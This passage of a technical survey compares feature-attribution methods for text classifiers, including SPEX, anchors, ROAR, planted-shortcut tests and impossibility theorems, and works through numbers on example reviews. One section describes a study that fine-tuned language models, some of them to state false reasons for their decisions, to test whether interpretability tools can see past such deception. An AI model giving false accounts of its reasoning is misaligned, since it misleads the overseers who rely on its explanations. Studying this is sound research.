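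SPEX chooses its masks so that the terms fall into groups. If a group contains only one large term, an error-correcting code, like those used to repair noisy radio signals, identifies which words belong to it. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, the resulting formula predicted the model's outputs on masked texts up to 20 per cent better than methods that score single words. The test used random masks, which typically remove about half the text, so it is weaker evidence of how well the formula handles small changes to the original. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if many sets of words matter.

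Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people. When asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true, GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1 per cent of the time. Shapley values attributed the wrong answer mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two words, together with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be over-fitted to the usual version of the puzzle, in which the trolley is heading towards the people. That seems likely, but rewriting the puzzle without those four words would test it more directly.

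SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this about tenfold by exploiting a pattern among the terms. In the samples studied, when a set of words had a large term, the sets with one word fewer also had large terms over 80 per cent of the time. Decision trees learn this kind of structure well, so ProxySPEX trains a collection of trees to imitate the model and extracts the interactions from them. It could miss an interaction whose smaller sets have no effect. For film reviews of 256 to 512 words, Butler and colleagues still collected thousands of model outputs per review.

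### Which words to show

ProxySPEX needed about 200 terms to describe a model's behaviour on one input, far more than most people would read. Even a list of single-word scores for a 400-word review is too long to read, so someone has to decide which words to highlight.

A top-k list is easy to read because it shows a fixed number of words, but the right number varies between texts. LIME's default of ten would show seven neutral words from the example review alongside the three that matter. A threshold lets the number vary, but a suitable threshold depends on the method and the output. A threshold of 0.05 in probability includes "dull" with Shapley values (−0.179) but not with leave-one-out (−0.023). To include counter-evidence, both rules should use the absolute values of the scores.

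Another option is to show the smallest set of words that keeps the prediction. In the example review, "superb" is enough, but so is "moving", and a reader who saw only "moving" would not learn that "superb" has a larger weight. Hase and colleagues discuss an objection by De Cao and colleagues, who considered a model that counts digits to decide whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. A single 8 preserves the answer "more 8s", although the model counted every digit. Hase and colleagues reply that the problem is the goal of the search rather than the use of search. They are right, but a minimal set, like the words left by input reduction, still shows only words that would have been enough for the prediction.

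Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, proposed anchors in 2018. An anchor is a set of words that almost guarantees the prediction while the rest of the text varies. The method generates many altered copies that keep the candidate words and measures how often the prediction stays the same. Among sets that reach a required rate, such as 95 per cent, it selects for those that occur in many altered copies, and these sets tend to be short.

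If "superb" stays in the example review and every other word has an even chance of being deleted, the prediction is always "positive". In "Not bad", keeping only one of the two words fixed preserves the prediction half the time. The anchor therefore has to contain both words, which captures their interaction but doesn't quantify it.

| Rule | Example review | "Not bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Word with the highest Shapley value | superb | not |
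| Shapley values of at least 1 in size | superb, moving, dull | not |
| Smallest set that keeps the prediction | superb, or moving | not, bad |
| Anchor | superb, or moving | not, bad |

The table uses log-odds for the Shapley values and counts a probability of exactly 0.5 as a failure to predict "positive". An anchor's guarantee covers only the kinds of altered copies that the method generated, so "superb" would not guarantee a positive prediction in a different review with several strong complaints. Anchors and minimal sets also leave out counter-evidence by design, which matters most for texts with evidence on both sides.

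### Searching for the best set

A program can search directly for a good set of words instead of choosing words by their scores. Hase and colleagues searched for sets that did well on two measures. Sufficiency is the fall in the predicted class's probability when only the chosen words remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when those words are removed, so higher is better. In the example review, "superb" and "moving" have a comprehensiveness of 0.788 and a sufficiency of −0.023, which is negative because removing "dull" raises the probability.

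There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 words from 100, so a search can try only a tiny fraction. The parallel local search that Hase and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. Start ten searches, each from a random set of the required size.
2. In each search, propose a nearby set that no search has tried, usually by swapping one chosen word for another.
3. Run the classifier and keep the new set only if it improves the measure.
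4. Repeat until the searches have used 1,000 runs in total, and return the best set.

They compared parallel local search with LIME, integrated gradients, anchors and several other searches on six datasets, giving each method roughly the same number of runs. Only parallel local search consistently beat random search, which tries random sets and keeps the best. Parallel local search's largest lead over the second-best method was 5.4 points for sufficiency, on questions about medical trials, and 17 points for comprehensiveness, on yes-or-no questions about a passage. On the five datasets with longer inputs, LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

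For short SST2 sentences, the researchers could check every possible set. Parallel local search came within 0.01 points of the best possible result on both measures, but random search was almost as good. The advantage of parallel local search therefore appears mainly in longer texts, where random search covers a smaller share of the possible sets.

A single LIME fit ranks all the words, so a user can cut the list at any length, whereas a search has to start again for each length. When Hase and colleagues divided the 1,000 runs among four lengths, the search methods won 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME won 8. On the longest texts, LIME took about 18 seconds per explanation, parallel local search 36 seconds and anchors about two minutes.

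The search optimises the same measures used to evaluate it, so good scores don't show that it found the words the model relied on. Like input reduction, it looks for unusual texts on which the model is especially confident. On the medical-trial questions, its sufficiency was about −20 points, meaning the model was much more confident with a few chosen words than with the full text. A user who wants to know what weakened the prediction would need a different search.

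### Letting the user choose the unit

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* presents MExGen, a tool that divides a text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases or words. It finds phrases by analysing the grammar of each sentence. Users can exclude parts such as punctuation or a fixed prompt. MExGen first scores large units and then splits only the most important ones, so long texts need fewer model runs.

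MExGen rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1, then splits up to k of the highest-scoring units above a threshold. If three sentences score 4, 0.5 and −3, the rescaled scores are 1, 0 and −1, and with a threshold of 0.5 MExGen would split only the first. Like *TextGenSHAP*, it could miss evidence that cancels within a unit such as the second sentence. It would also leave the third whole, although that sentence contains the strongest counter-evidence. Users who want to see inside either sentence can select it for splitting by hand.

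In seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, tested on summarization and question answering, MExGen's highlights were better than PartitionSHAP's at predicting which deletions would change the output. MExGen's leave-one-out version did nearly as well as its versions of LIME and Shapley values. This suggests that choosing good units of text can matter more than using a sophisticated scoring method, although the tests did not include an ordinary classifier.

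*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is an interactive tool that lets users define the units themselves. Study participants considered the resulting explanations more useful than those from PartitionSHAP and MExGen. People may prefer units that match their own reading of a text, so this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. CafGa also plots how the model's output changes as it deletes or restores the highlighted units, so users can check their choices.

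The choice of units can hide evidence even if every score is correct. If a user treats "the score is moving, but the plot is dull" as one unit in the example review, it gets 0.5 in log-odds, which hides the separate scores of 2 and −1.5. Showing a span's score together with the scores of its parts, and stating the interaction if the parts don't sum to the whole, is safer.

### Words or spans?

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans. They used BERT and BART, another transformer, on SNLI and on FEVER, where a model checks a claim against evidence. Both tasks require comparing two texts. They built the spans by grouping tokens with strong interactions, and scored each pair of spans by averaging the scores of the token pairs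 in it. They made all three types of explanation highlight the same number of tokens, because a test that removes everything highlighted gives longer explanations an unfair advantage.

Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven of twelve comparisons, and token pairs had the best in the other five. Spans never did, probably because they include connecting words that the prediction doesn't depend on. But spans had the best sufficiency in seven comparisons, and they agreed better than single tokens with the words that people had marked as important. In nine of twelve comparisons, spans were also the most useful for training a second model to predict the first model's answers.

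The advantage in sufficiency is limited, since on FEVER the spans often did no better than randomly chosen tokens. Sun and colleagues also tested only tasks with two input texts, where the important relation often links a phrase in one text to a phrase in the other. Their results may not apply to sentiment classification, where an interaction such as "not bad" usually lies within a single phrase.

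*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) illustrates the appeal of spans with a claim about "the most populous county in the USA" and evidence about "Los Angeles County". A link between these two phrases is more plausible to a reader than one between "USA" and "California", but it is not necessarily more faithful to the model.

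## Testing whether the highlighted words are the ones the model used

We can compare attributions for the example classifier with its true weights. BERT has no such weights, so researchers test attributions indirectly. In most tests, they remove the highlighted words and measure how the output changes. In others, they retrain the model on the altered texts, or plant a cue in the training data so that they know the correct attribution. The best method often differs from test to test.

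### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, presented seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that justify each label. They also defined comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two measures that Hase and colleagues later used in their searches:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

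Here p is the probability of the predicted class. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, and neither measure needs human marks.

A highlight can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the review with two strong phrases of praise, suppose an explanation highlights only "absolute triumph". That phrase alone gives a probability of 0.998, so sufficiency is an almost perfect 0.002. But comprehensiveness is only 0.011, because "pure joy" remains when the highlighted phrase is removed.

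Attribution methods score every word, so the tester has to decide how many of the top words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and average the results. For the fourteen-word example review, with fractions of a word rounded up, the true weights give these scores:

| Share of words highlighted | Number of words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
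|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.348 | 0.018 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.348 | 0.018 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.788 | −0.023 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.788 | −0.023 |
| 50% | 7 | 0.788 | −0.023 |
| Average | | 0.612 | −0.006 |

These averages depend only on how a method ranks the words. Leave-one-out, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients all rank "superb" first, "moving" second and "dull" last, so all four get the same scores. Yet when they explain the probability, their attributions for "dull" range from −0.023 to −0.202, and we can't use comprehensiveness to decide which of these numbers to believe.

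The averages also depend on the model and on the length of the text, so they are hard to interpret without a comparison. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also report scores for random rankings. On e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human rationales, comprehensiveness was 0.437 for LIME, 0.180 for simple gradients and 0.081 for random rankings. LIME beat simple gradients on both measures on six of the seven datasets. The exception was a set of long medical articles, on which the model performed poorly.

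On film reviews, attention weights scored higher than LIME on plausibility, measured by agreement with the human rationales (0.417 against 0.280, on a scale from 0 to 1), but lower on faithfulness, measured by comprehensiveness (0.129 against 0.187).

Both measures rely on texts with missing words, so they have the same out-of-distribution problem as the perturbation methods. Words that count against the prediction complicate both measures further.

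### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to avoid this out-of-distribution problem with a procedure called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute attributions for every example in the training and test sets.
2. In each example, replace the features that have the highest attributions with an uninformative value.
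3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
5. Repeat with different shares of the features removed, and compare the results with those for features chosen at random.

If the attributions found the important features, the new model has little left to learn from, and its accuracy should be low.

The experiments used images. A network trained on intact photographs was 76.7 per cent accurate, but this fell to 0.5 per cent when a random 90 per cent of the pixels were replaced by an average colour. A new network trained on such damaged photographs reached 63.5 per cent. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

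By this test, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that passes back only positive slopes) were no better than a random choice of pixels. Averaging the squares of 15 noisy estimates, or taking their variance, did much better, but averaging the estimates themselves did worse than using a single estimate.

The retrained model is not the one the user wants to explain, but Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed features were very probably informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the features may have been useless, or other features may carry the same information. The researchers test several levels of removal because a sudden fall in accuracy at one level can reveal a set of redundant features.

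Cai and colleagues argue that ROAR can penalise correct attributions, because a retrained model can learn from useful features that the original model may have ignored. Worse, ROAR removes the features with the highest signed scores, so features with negative scores stay in the data.

Suppose the word "dull" occurs in 450 of 1,000 negative reviews and in 100 of 1,000 positive ones, which matches its weight of −1.5. ROAR removes "dull" from the negative reviews, where it supports the prediction, but leaves it in the positive reviews, where it counts against the prediction. The word then appears only in positive reviews, so a retrained classifier can treat it as a perfect sign of praise. The classifier's accuracy stays high, which makes the attributions look bad even though they were right. Cai and colleagues prove more generally that when two classes share a feature, this kind of removal makes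 the feature more informative about the class.

One remedy is to remove features in order of their absolute scores. Redundant features can still distort this test, so Cai and colleagues prefer to keep only the highest-scoring features and count high accuracy after retraining as a success. They also replace full retraining with a brief update of the classifier head on a tenth of the data, which is about 100 times faster.

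The change affects which method ranks first. On three small image datasets with 90 per cent of the pixels removed, all three gradient methods did worse than random choice under the standard form of ROAR. When the test kept the top pixels instead, integrated gradients came first every time. Cai and colleagues take this as support for their version because they had predicted the result from theory. But they replaced removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, which probably gave that method an advantage. Integrated gradients also did no better than random choice on a large image transformer.

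*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another distortion, a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores, and recommends more caution in using them.

ROAR also requires a lot of computation for text. The training set of e-SNLI has about 549,000 examples, so LIME, with its default of 5,000 altered copies per example, would need about 2.7 billion runs of the classifier before any retraining began. Hase and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues instead train one model from the start on texts with some words removed, so that altered inputs resemble its training data. This takes much less computation, and the user tests the same model that gave the prediction.

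### A comparison across three tasks and three architectures

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) ran one of the first broad comparisons of explanation methods for text. They trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, which looks at short windows of neighbouring words, on each of three tasks: e-SNLI, long film reviews and tweet sentiment.

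One study measured faithfulness by masking 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and recording how fast the model's performance fell. Gradient methods did best. On e-SNLI, the best method for all three architectures was a version of gradient × input that multiplies each gradient by the matching embedding value and takes the L2 norm of the products.

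The L2 version has no sign. The study also included a version that averages the products, which keeps the sign and ranks the words exactly as ordinary gradient × input does, because an average is the sum divided by a constant. Over all the properties in the study, on a scale from 0 to 1, the averaged version scored between 0.31 and 0.43 for BERT, while the L2 version scored between 0.68 and 0.80. The good result for "gradient methods" therefore doesn't extend to the signed version, which is the one that can show counter-evidence. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the averaged version scores lower because averaging so many numbers smooths out the differences between words.

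The ranking of methods changed when they tested whether attributions predict the model's confidence. For each text, they compared the attribution scores for the predicted class with those for the other classes, and used the differences to predict the model's probability with a logistic regression. LIME, occlusion and sampled Shapley values gave the most accurate predictions.

This follows partly from how these methods work. By completeness, the Shapley values for "positive" in the example review sum to 0.471, the rise in probability from the empty text. Those for "negative" sum to −0.471. If the empty text always has a probability of 0.5, anyone can work out the model's confidence from the difference between the two sums. The L2 norm of the gradient fails completely in the two-class case because the gradients of the two probabilities are exact opposites, so their norms are equal and the difference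 is always zero.

The study measured three more properties:

- agreement with human rationales;
- whether models with similar internal activations for a text get similar explanations of it;
- whether texts that produce similar activations in one model get similar explanations.

When scores were averaged over all five properties, a gradient method came first or second for each of the nine combinations of task and architecture. LIME came first in two of them, including BERT on e-SNLI, where it averaged 0.809, compared with 0.523 for occlusion and 0.201 for random scores. Because the average mixes faithfulness with plausibility, it is a poor guide to which words the model used.

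### Planting a cue in the training data

The protocol that Bastings and colleagues use to plant artificial cues has six steps:

1. Choose a kind of shortcut that a model might learn, such as a single token that determines the label.
2. Take a real dataset and add artificial examples, which are copies of real texts with the shortcut inserted and the label set to match. Also build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
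3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data, and check that both do about equally well on ordinary texts.
4. Check that the first model gets nearly everything right on the artificial test set, while the second is at chance.
5. Compute attributions for the first model on the artificial test set.
6. Measure how often the shortcut tokens come at the top of the ranking.

In the experiments, the artificial examples made the datasets 20 per cent larger. Models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7 per cent accurate on the artificial test sets, compared with 50 per cent for models trained on the original data. Therefore, only the shortcut could explain the mixed-data models' predictions on those test sets.

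The researchers planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one new token means "positive" and another means "negative". In the second, these tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present. In the last, both label tokens appear and their order determines the label. The last two kinds imitate patterns such as "3 out of 10", in which the "3" means nothing by itself.

The table gives precision on SST2, which is the share of shortcut tokens found among the top one or top two. The ranges for integrated gradients cover different baselines and outputs:

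| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.29–0.81 | 0.18–0.58 | 0.10–0.71 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.69–0.87 | 0.68–0.85 |
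| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

For BERT, the simplest method is almost perfect and gradient × input mostly fails. For the LSTM, gradient × input finds most of the tokens, while the gradient norm typically finds only one token of each pair. On a third dataset of toxic comments, the gradient norm finds even the LSTM's single-token shortcuts only 37 per cent of the time.

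Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. That may explain why the gradient norm works, but not why gradient × input fails. BERT rescales each token's embedding to a standard size before its first layer, so changing the embedding's length has little effect. Gradient × input measures this effect, so it may miss most of the token's influence on the prediction.

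Settings had a large effect too. LIME usually did better with an unknown token in place of deleted words than with a mask token. Going from 100 to 1,000 copies improved its results, but going to 3,000 added little. The results for integrated gradients barely changed between 100 and 1,000 steps.

Explaining logits rather than probabilities made a difference only for integrated gradients. With BERT and a baseline of mask tokens, logits gave higher precision in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, for example 0.71 against 0.48 for the single-token shortcut on SST2. Each model turned its logit into a probability with a sigmoid, so the logits are log-odds, and the result gives some experimental support, on text, for explaining log-odds rather than probabilities.

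A method that finds planted shortcuts every time may still give the wrong scores to words in ordinary text. A planted shortcut determines the label completely, whereas in an ordinary review many words each contribute a little, some of them against the prediction. The results also come from a single training run per model. They do support the specific recommendation that Bastings and colleagues make, which is to use the gradient norm to find out whether a simple combination of tokens could determine BERT's label.

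### Predicting the decisions of 720 language models

Both comparisons cover small classifiers from before 2023, so their rankings are now mainly of historical interest. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attributions help someone predict what a language model will do with new inputs.

The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. Each input describes ten fields in words, such as a car's colour and horsepower. The answer depends on a hidden decision tree that uses one to four of the fields, and each copy learned a different tree.

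A third of the models also learned to state their true reasons. Another third learned to give false reasons that cite irrelevant fields, and the rest learned to give none. This matters because a tool that examines a model's internals can seem useful when asking the model would have worked as well.

For each model, a stronger language model saw ten inputs with the model's answers, in most cases together with the output of one tool. It wrote down the rule that it thought the model followed, and another language model applied this rule to the remaining 90 inputs. The table shows the average percentage of answers predicted correctly:

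| Information besides the ten answers | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Size of the gradient for each field | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

Relevance patching is a gradient-like method that borrows rules from relevance propagation. Asking the models for their reasons worked best when they gave true ones. Otherwise, the two gradient methods helped most, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Four other kinds of tool, which look for meaningful features or pathways inside the network, did not reliably help.

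The gain was much larger for the simpler task of naming the fields in the rule. On a scale that combines missed fields and false alarms, relevance patching scored 78 when the models gave no reasons, compared with 62 for the ten answers alone. The attributions showed which fields mattered but not the thresholds, such as how much horsepower was enough. When the rule had four fields, every approach predicted only 57 to 61 per cent of the answers.

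Zhong and colleagues also examined what explained the variation in each tool's scores. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56 per cent of the variation for relevance patching and 19 per cent for gradients, but 2 per cent or less for most of the other tools. Scores from those tools depended mostly on which field was being scored, regardless of whether the model used it.

A program with no access to the network did about as well as the gradient methods. It searched for decision trees consistent with the ten answers, and predicted 77.1 per cent correctly for models that gave no reasons and 78.5 per cent for those that gave false ones. It had an advantage, however, because its search was limited to trees and the rule was a tree. The main comparison also leaves out LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients, so it doesn't show that gradients are better than those methods.

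### What attributions can't guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, approach the question mathematically. They consider a user who knows a feature's attribution and has to choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input. For example, the output might rise when the feature increases, or it might fall. Specificity is the user's probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, in each case for the least favourable model. The theorem is that, however the user decides,

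specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets ½ for both, which already reaches this limit. The theorem has four conditions:

- The attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do.
- The features vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values.
- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
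- The possible models are varied enough that behaviour near the input places little restriction on behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

A model with a single feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 between them. The feature's attribution is 1 by completeness. If a second model's output rises to 2 halfway and then falls to 1, the attribution is still 1, but the output is falling at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model that combines any behaviour near the input with any attribution.

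This result concerns what attribution methods can guarantee. It doesn't show that attributions are usually wrong, because real models are not chosen to mislead, and the methods are exactly right for linear models. But the experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used attributions to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

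The theorem does not cover words that are either present or absent, but a similar problem arises for them. As with "Not bad", a word can have the same Shapley value in two classifiers even though deleting it changes their outputs in opposite directions.

The theorem is about what follows when a method has both completeness and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. Other papers sometimes misstate it. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

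Caraker and colleagues give a computer-checked proof of a different impossibility result, about rankings of how important features are to a model overall. If two features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect each model accurately, stay the same when the model is retrained, and always put one feature above the other. Retraining can produce two equally good models that rely on the features in opposite orders, so an accurate ranking has to change. "Tour" and "force" could behave like this if they occurred only in "tour de force", because one training run might put the weight on "tour" and another on "force".

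Averaging the importance scores over many retrained models makes the ranking stable, although it can leave words tied. The averaged scores help identify which words are useful for the task, but explaining one classifier's decision requires the scores for that classifier, even if a retrained copy would have different ones.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define their question precisely and then answer it by running the model. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, for example, a user can try random values of the feature within the range of interest and see whether the output ever changes by more than some amount ε. This never raises a false alarm. After n tries, the probability of detecting a real effect is at least

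1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the size of the range and L is the steepest slope that the model can have. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five tries are enough for a probability of 92 per cent. The cost rises steeply when several features change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs.

Many questions about text need far fewer runs. One run can show whether the classifier still labels a review positive without "absolute triumph" and "pure joy". The developer who suspected that a classifier associates certain names with a sentiment could replace "eastwood" with 100 other surnames and compare the log-odds. If the log-odds hardly vary, the classifier doesn't treat "eastwood" as special in that sentence, whatever the four highlights suggested.

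Attributions are still useful for choosing which words to test. A 400-word review has about 80,000 pairs of words, too many to test without some idea of where to start. But once an attribution has highlighted particular words, it is better to check them with a few runs of the classifier than to rely on the attribution score.

### Why the tests disagree

A test of faithfulness is also a set of questions put to the model, and a method tends to do well when the questions match what it computes. We can see this by using attributions of the probability in the example review to predict the effects of two deletions. The predicted fall in probability is the sum of the deleted words' attributions:

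| Method | Fall predicted for deleting "dull" | Fall predicted for deleting "superb" and "moving" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −0.023 | 0.501 |
| Gradient × input | −0.043 | 0.142 |
| LIME, default kernel | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Shapley values | −0.179 | 0.650 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.202 | 0.672 |
| Actual fall | −0.023 | 0.788 |

Leave-one-out predicts the effect of deleting "dull" exactly, because it measures that deletion, and integrated gradients is the least accurate. For the larger deletion, integrated gradients is the most accurate and leave-one-out is second to last. Both tests are fair, but they favour different methods. A test that uses only the ranking, such as comprehensiveness, gives all five methods the same score. If the methods explained the log-odds instead, all five would predict both effects perfectly.

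DeYoung and colleagues found LIME more faithful than gradients, while Atanasova and colleagues found the opposite a year later, although both used e-SNLI and film reviews. The earlier study removed up to half of the words and measured the probability of the predicted class. The later one masked up to all of the words and measured task performance. If the probability of the right label falls from 0.99 to 0.60, comprehensiveness (the drop in probability) rises by 0.39, but performance doesn't change because the label is still right. The classifiers also differed, since the earlier study put an LSTM on top of BERT. Any of these differences could help explain the conflicting results.

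Some disagreements arise because methods with the same name use different formulas. Averaging gradients over the numbers in the embedding was among the better methods in Atanasova and colleagues' tests, but Bastings and colleagues found only about 40 per cent of BERT's planted tokens with it. This may be because some software takes the absolute value of each gradient before averaging. Bastings and colleagues also blame averaged gradients for another study's finding single-token shortcuts only 12 to 13 per cent of the time.

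A published ranking of explanation methods is therefore weak evidence about a new classifier, even if the study behind it was sound. A developer worried about shortcuts can instead plant one in a copy of the training data, train the same architecture on it, and see which method highlights the shortcut.

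## Confident predictions on texts with mixed signals

The example classifier gives the review "The acting is superb and the score is moving, but the plot is dull" a 0.971 probability of being positive. A user may reasonably ask how the complaint about the plot affected this prediction, but attribution methods differ more on "dull" than on any other word in the review.

### How much of the complaint each method shows

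The classifier gives "dull" half the weight of "superb". The table shows the size of the attribution for "dull" divided by that for "superb". The last column adds one more word of praise with a weight of 3, which raises the probability to 0.998:

| Method and output explained | Original review | With more praise |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three methods below, log-odds | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients, probability | 0.500 | 0.500 |
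| Shapley values, probability | 0.457 | 0.557 |
| Leave-one-out, probability | 0.065 | 0.042 |

LIME's default kernel gives 0.36 for the original review.

Saturation explains the differences. The probability is 0.971, so removing a complaint can raise it by at most 0.029, and no complaint in this review can have a leave-one-out score larger than that in magnitude. Even if "dull" had a weight of −10, its score would hardly change if extra praise kept the probability at 0.971.

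Shapley values reduce this problem but can overstate counter-evidence. In the longer review, "superb" is often added to praise that has already brought the probability close to 1, so it loses a larger share of its credit than "dull" does. Integrated gradients keeps the true ratio in both reviews, but only because this classifier's log-odds are a plain sum.

### Outweighed, ignored or cancelled

A probability of 0.971 doesn't show whether the classifier used the complaint. In the original classifier, the praise outweighs the complaint. Another classifier might give "superb" a weight of 2, "moving" 1.5 and "dull" 0. Its log-odds for the review would also be 3.5, but the complaint would have no effect on them.

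| Text | Probability if praise outweighs "dull" | Probability if the classifier ignores "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Without "dull" | 0.993 | 0.971 |
| Without "superb" and "moving" | 0.182 | 0.500 |

Deleting "dull" from the full review changes the probability by only 0.023 in one classifier and not at all in the other. The difference between the classifiers is obvious once the praise is removed. Attributions can therefore predict a model's confidence, a property Atanasova and colleagues tested for, without showing how the model handled a complaint.

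Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Signed Evidence Flow*, propose a score for this hidden disagreement:

conflict = 2 × the smaller of support and opposition / (support + opposition)

Support is the sum of the positive attributions, and opposition is the total size of the negative ones. The conflict score is 0 when all the attributions have the same sign and 1 when support equals opposition. The original classifier has support of 5 and opposition of 1.5, so its score is 0.46. The classifier that ignores "dull" has a score of 0.

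For attributions that sum to the log-odds, Opoku and Banahene prove that confidence determines the conflict score only if it also determines the total evidence. In the example, the totals are 6.5 and 3.5 even though the confidence is the same.

A high conflict score doesn't make a prediction easier to overturn in absolute terms. Opoku and Banahene define the flip margin as the amount of evidence that would have to move from the winning side to the losing side to produce a tie. This is half the difference between support and opposition, or 1.75 for both classifiers. With more conflict, the margin is a smaller share of the total evidence, but whether that matters depends on how evidence varies in practice.

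Opoku and Banahene ran their experiments on tables of data, such as medical and financial records, rather than text. On several tasks, adding the conflict score to confidence and one other measure improved the ranking of likely errors. The largest gain was 0.144 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On some other tasks, confident predictions with little conflict were more likely to be wrong than those with more conflict. They therefore recommend checking on held-out data whether high or low conflict indicates errors before using the score to select predictions for human review.

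The conflict score also depends on how accurate the attributions are. With leave-one-out scores for the probability, the original classifier's conflict score falls from 0.46 to 0.09. Opoku and Banahene suggest one construction that makes leave-one-out scores add up correctly by spreading the error equally over all features, but this can create conflict. For example, the classifier that adds 3 only for the complete phrase "tour de force" might be given a fourteen-word text with no other evidence. Leave-one-out gives the three words 3 each, 6 too much in total. After the correction, each of the eleven neutral words gets −0.43, and the text has a conflict score of 0.76 without containing any counter-evidence.

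The complaint might also cancel some of the praise inside the network, before either affects the output. Suppose a classifier adds 3.5 for "superb" and then adds the output of a single neuron:

ReLU(0.9a − b)

Here a is 1 if "moving" is present, b is 1 if "dull" is present, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with 0. When both words are present, the neuron's input is −0.1, so its output is 0 and the log-odds are again 3.5. Without "dull", the neuron would add 0.9 to the log-odds.

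| Method | Score of "moving" | Score of "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | −0.9 |
| Shapley values | 0.45 | −0.45 |

Integrated gradients fails here because a and b grow together along its path from zero vectors to the full text. The neuron's input is never positive, so its slope is zero throughout. Completeness still holds, since the neuron's output is 0 at both ends of the path. Switching from the probability to the log-odds doesn't help, because the zero slope arises inside the network.

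Shapley values split the 0.9 equally, because "dull" lowers the output only if it comes after "moving".

### Testing the complaint directly

A few runs of the classifier can distinguish these cases without relying on an attribution method:

1. Record the log-odds of the predicted class for the full text.
2. Remove all the passages that seem to count against the prediction, and record the log-odds again.
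3. Restore those passages, remove all the supporting ones, and record the log-odds.
4. Remove both groups and record the log-odds.

The result of step 1 minus that of step 2 is the effect of the counter-evidence when the support is present. The result of step 3 minus that of step 4 is its effect when the support is absent. For the example review:

| How the classifier treats "dull" | Effect with the praise | Effect without the praise |
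|---|---|---|
| Praise outweighs it | −1.5 | −1.5 |
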